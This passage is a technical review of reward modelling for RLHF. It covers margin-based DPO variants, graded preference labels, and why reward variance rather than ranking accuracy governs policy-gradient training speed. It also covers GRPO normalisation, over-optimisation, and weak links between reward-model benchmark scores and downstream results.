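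Another experiment compares losses when the model's limited capacity makes a margin of 1 hard to satisfy. On HH-RLHF, the logistic loss reached 71.6% ranking accuracy, a squared loss 94.5% and a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, 99.7%. Human preferences are rarely predictable enough for 99.7% accuracy on new pairs, so this figure probably reflects fit to the training labels. Fitting labels that closely is risky when some are wrong. If a mislabelled pair has a score difference of u = −3, the gradient of the cubic hinge loss is about 50 times as large as that of the logistic loss.

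The tests on standard preference data are more informative. They compare SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. The table shows ranking accuracy. "Similar" pairs have a below-median embedding distance, and "most similar" pairs are the closest fifth.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
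| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO was best in every row, and its average margin matched SimPO's fixed margin of 0.7. Because SimPO also drops the reference model, the comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the margin. The largest improvement came on the most similar pairs, where SA-DPO's margin is smallest, and the theory does not explain why.

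SA-DPO's responses also beat standard DPO's in 58.5% of direct comparisons on 200 prompts (95% interval roughly 52% to 65%). The judge was PairRM, a model that predicts preferences, rather than a person.

### Margins and graded labels in practice

Some developers ask labellers to grade how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three common ways to use these grades. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preferences from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 instead. A third method treats the grades as probabilities, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Under Bradley–Terry, these correspond to reward differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the choice of percentages fixes the scale of the reward. The paper objects that none of these methods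 rests on a model of how people assign grades, and recommends ordinal regression, which estimates all its parameters from the data.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical grades by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If A's advantage over B is greater than C's over D, the model's current score difference between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. They add this margin to DPO and compare it with other margins on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first experiment, they use UltraFeedback's ratings to determine which preference is stronger. In the second, they use GPT-4.1-mini's judgments and train all methods on only 5,000 preferences. They measure win rates against DPO without a margin, using a larger reward model as the judge.

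| Method | Accuracy, first experiment | Win rate, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Win rate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Loss scaled by ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
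| Compared preferences, each used equally | 80.0% | 57.8% | – | – |

A fixed margin did not improve accuracy in either experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ranking well requires one. Judging by the win rates, accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the trained model's responses. In the second experiment, the most accurate method had the lowest win rate. In the first, using each preference equally often raised accuracy by almost 9 points over random pairs but lowered the win rate. Chittepu and colleagues found that this method got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. Pairwise accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, while regret is larger for errors on strong preferences.

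Their labels also contain information that a reward based only on order would discard. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 keep their order when cubed to 0, 8 and 27, but the larger gap moves from the lower two to the upper two. The higher win rates suggest that the relative sizes of reward differences are useful in training a language model.

Other evidence on graded labels is mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models to predict a distribution over ratings, then adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad". Across models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the added labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered scores on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The labels' main advantage may be an absolute scale, which lets developers reject every response when all of them are bad.

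In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on both ordinary comparisons and numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They tested it on prompts unlike the training data, in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 drafts. A separate reward model scored the responses from joint training higher than those from Bradley–Terry training alone. The improvement remained when they used only the score learned from comparisons, so training on ratings had also improved how that score ordered responses. Averaging the scores of two models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, did worse in best-of-N sampling than the Bradley–Terry model alone, because ratings were scarcer and the model trained only on them was too weak.

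## Training a language model on a perfectly ranked reward

No reward model gives better results with greedy choice or best-of-N sampling than one that orders every response correctly. Training a language model on that reward model's scores can still go badly, because training also depends on the size of the score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly ranked reward can improve a language model arbitrarily slowly, while a reward that misorders almost every pair of responses can improve it much faster.

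### How scores change the model

In policy-gradient training, the language model writes responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The aim is to raise the average score V = Σ π(y) r(y), usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose there are only a few possible responses, and each has its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

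π(y) = e^θ(y) / Σ e^θ(z).

Raising θ(y) slightly increases π(y) at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces every other probability π(z) at a rate of π(y)π(z). Leaving out the KL penalty, the effect on the average score is

π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ π(z) r(z) = π(y) (r(y) − V),

where the sum runs over all responses. The gradient for each logit is thus the response's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average score. It is small if the response is rare or if its score is close to the average.

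Training moves each logit in proportion to its gradient. When the scores come from r̂, the average true reward therefore changes at the rate

Σ π(y)² (r*(y) − V*) (r̂(y) − V̂),

where V* and V̂ are the current averages of the true reward and the score. In the table, responses A, B and C always have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and every set of scores ranks them correctly.

| Probabilities (A, B, C) | Scores used in training | Gradients of the logits | Reward variance | Initial rate of increase in true reward |
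|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each | 2, 1, 0 | 0.333, 0, −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 1/3 each | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.0033, 0, −0.0033 | 0.00007 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1%, 49.95%, 49.95% | 2, 1, 0 | 0.0015, 0.2490, −0.2505 | 0.252 | 0.125 |
| 0.1%, 49.95%, 49.95% | 2, 0.01, 0 | 0.0020, 0.0015, −0.0035 | 0.004 | 0.0013 |

Shrinking the scores by a factor of 100 makes the true reward rise 100 times more slowly. In the last row, the scores still range from 0 to 2, but the only large difference involves a response that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. The true reward again rises about 100 times more slowly than it does with the true rewards.

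Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt, Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)², where V is the mean score. It equals half the average squared score difference between two responses drawn at random from the policy. The squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − V)², which is never larger than the reward variance because π(y)² is at most π(y). The gradient is therefore small whenever reward variance is low, even if the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%.

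### Three theorems

A real language model builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all responses share the same parameters. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) showed that low reward variance leads to a near-zero gradient here too. That alone does not prove that training is slow, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least

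a constant × (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

This holds with or without a KL penalty. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The bound's constant is too small for the bound to predict the actual time, because it includes 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum length of a response. When L is 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2.1 million.

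The second theorem compares training with two reward models from any initial policy. One ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same score to all responses that the policy is likely to produce, which makes training arbitrarily slow. The other gives its highest score to one good response and reverses the order of all the rest, like the first section's model with a pairwise accuracy of 2%. Training with this second model takes time at most of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good response. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models make training slow. For long texts, p is tiny for any single response, so even the faster training may take far too long in practice.

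According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. Suppose responses A and B are both good. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. A language model that often produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a language model that often produces B but almost never A, even if the two language models start with the same average true reward.

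The first theorem covers any language model that uses softmax to choose each token. The other two require a tabular policy, in which every complete response has its own logit, as in the example above. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

### Experiments with a perfectly ranked reward

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the language model itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, instead of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. For a sixth reward, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged.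 They put all rewards on a common scale before training the language model.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly ranked, squashed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
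| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squashed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward also worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had lower variance than all five learned rewards. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. Accurate rewards also changed the language model less, as measured by KL divergence, for a given improvement.

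The squashed reward is less extreme than it sounds because it leaves the reward unchanged on half of the prompts. The experiment therefore resembles training on the true reward with only those prompts. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts affected or the scaling factor made little difference to the trends.

Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training score after one epoch and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with both, in large part because the artificial reward combines perfect accuracy with slow progress. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, variance still correlated at 0.66 to 0.94 with the increase in the training score, but only at 0.26 to 0.41 with the increase in true reward. Variance therefore predicts how fast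 the language model learns what the reward model favours much more reliably than it predicts whether the responses get better. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase in true reward better than variance alone in every variant, although the correlation was only 0.29 in one of them.

A second set of experiments used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in true reward after two epochs, with the reward variance in brackets.

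| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.124 (0.32) |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.105 (0.26) |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.097 (0.30) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 (0.55) | 0.274 (0.64) | 0.101 (0.34) |

A different reward model came first for each language model, although the difference between the top two for Pythia-1B is within the margin of error. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance in every column and never came first. Training Llama-3.2-1B with it raised that reward model's score by 0.898 but the true reward by only 0.274. RM-Gemma-2B correctly ordered about two thirds of the language models' own response pairs, fewer than the other three reward models.

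### What rescaling can repair

Multiplying the scores raises a low variance, but Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates, and in their preliminary experiments it did not change the trends. Shrinking a reward by the same factor everywhere, however, shrinks the sampling noise along with the signal, so multiplying the scores restores both. Razin and colleagues already correct for this uniform shrinkage by putting reward models on a common scale. Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, also largely corrects for it, because it adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients.

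Neither method helps if the scores are squashed on only some prompts, because those prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. *Vanishing Gradients* makes this point about Adam. It also explains why the artificial reward slowed training even after normalisation.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, can remove this second part. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets out, computes the advantage of each as

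(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Multiplying all scores for a prompt by 0.001 makes no difference in GRPO, because the factor cancels out. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models but not with the squashed one, so they did not test whether GRPO closes the gap.

GRPO can only magnify score differences that already exist within a sampled group. If all responses in a group have the same score, they provide no signal, and *REATS* (2026) warns that a reward with flat regions causes this problem however it is rescaled. In the last row of the first table, a group of eight contains the best response, A, less than 1% of the time. GRPO would magnify the difference of 0.01 between B and C, so the model would soon favor B, but it would still rarely sample A.

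A similar limit applies when responses are scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the GRPO gradient is then at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's scores, even though GRPO divides by that standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1 if half the responses are right and 0.48 if one in 16 is right.

Normalising each group can also magnify the reward model's mistakes. A reward model often misorders two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.01, and GRPO can give this mistake as much weight as a correct judgement about a gap of 4. Without normalisation, a small score difference has a small effect. *Smooth Operator* (2026) raises a related concern about difficult tasks on which all early attempts score close to zero, and proposes smaller updates when scores are low.

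Another approach changes the relative sizes of the differences between scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores in a group to increase their variance while keeping their average and order. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the increase in variance cancels out, and only the change in relative spacing affects training.

### Slow progress or the wrong goal

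Low variance makes optimisation slow, so both the training score and the true reward barely move, and more training can help. If the reward model ranks a bad response first, the training score may rise quickly while the true reward falls, and more training does harm. For example, reversing the scores in the first row of the first table leaves the variance at 0.667 but makes the true reward fall at a rate of 0.222. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term over-optimisation for cases where quality first improves and later declines as the reward model's score keeps rising.

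Without a KL penalty, the average score under a perfectly ranked reward is highest when the language model always gives the best response, so with enough training this reward might be expected to outperform others. Razin and colleagues argue that speed still matters because developers usually train for only a few epochs, partly to avoid over-optimisation. Their experiments also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which makes the optimal policy on the squashed prompts almost the same as the starting model. More training could therefore improve responses to those prompts only through what the model learns from other prompts.

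Training can also slow down after a fast start. In the third row of the first table, A is the best response, but its gradient is only 0.0015 while B's is 0.249, so the model shifts towards B. If B's probability reaches 99.9% and A's is 0.1%, the reward variance falls from 0.252 to 0.001, and A's gradient is still only 0.001.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that such a delay can be arbitrarily long. In its simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. Training on the true rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives that response −1 as well, the policy moves directly to the best one. Training is faster with the wrong scores even though their initial variance is lower, so initial variance does not fully predict training speed.

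The same effect appears when developers give partial credit. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to satisfy two constraints in each response, one much easier than the other. When each constraint was worth half a point, the model learned only the easier one. When it got a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

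*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. Later comparisons also find only a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Among eight strong reward models that Malik and colleagues class as on-policy, scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. After training with PPO, another common policy-gradient method, the language models scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model, and the correlation across all eight was about −0.2. Because the language models' scores differed by at most 1.2 points, the comparison mainly shows that a 13-point difference on the benchmark mattered little.

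*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* covers a wider range, with 13 reward models and four language models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when accuracy was measured on prompts used in training. One InternLM2 reward model, which was 82.8% accurate on these prompts, produced the largest gain of the 13 for OLMo-2-1B, at 0.281, but lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.945. According to a GPT judge, the trained Llama model beat its original version in only 0.9% of comparisons. Low variance cannot explain this result, because it slows training, which would have left the model almost unchanged.

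Another measure, "harm-aware" accuracy, ignores a ranking mistake if the worse responses score below the language model's current average, since training usually makes such responses less likely anyway. It generally predicted the gains better, but its correlations with them also stayed below 0.4. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harmful InternLM2 model scored higher on this measure than four reward models that improved the language model.

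*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Their accuracy on a benchmark based on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score that also assesses the reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and this narrow range could partly explain their weaker correlation.

Testing on more relevant responses may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the language model's own responses tended to cause over-optimisation. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar mismatch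 for image captions. Retraining a reward model on verified outputs of the captioning model improved its selection of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.
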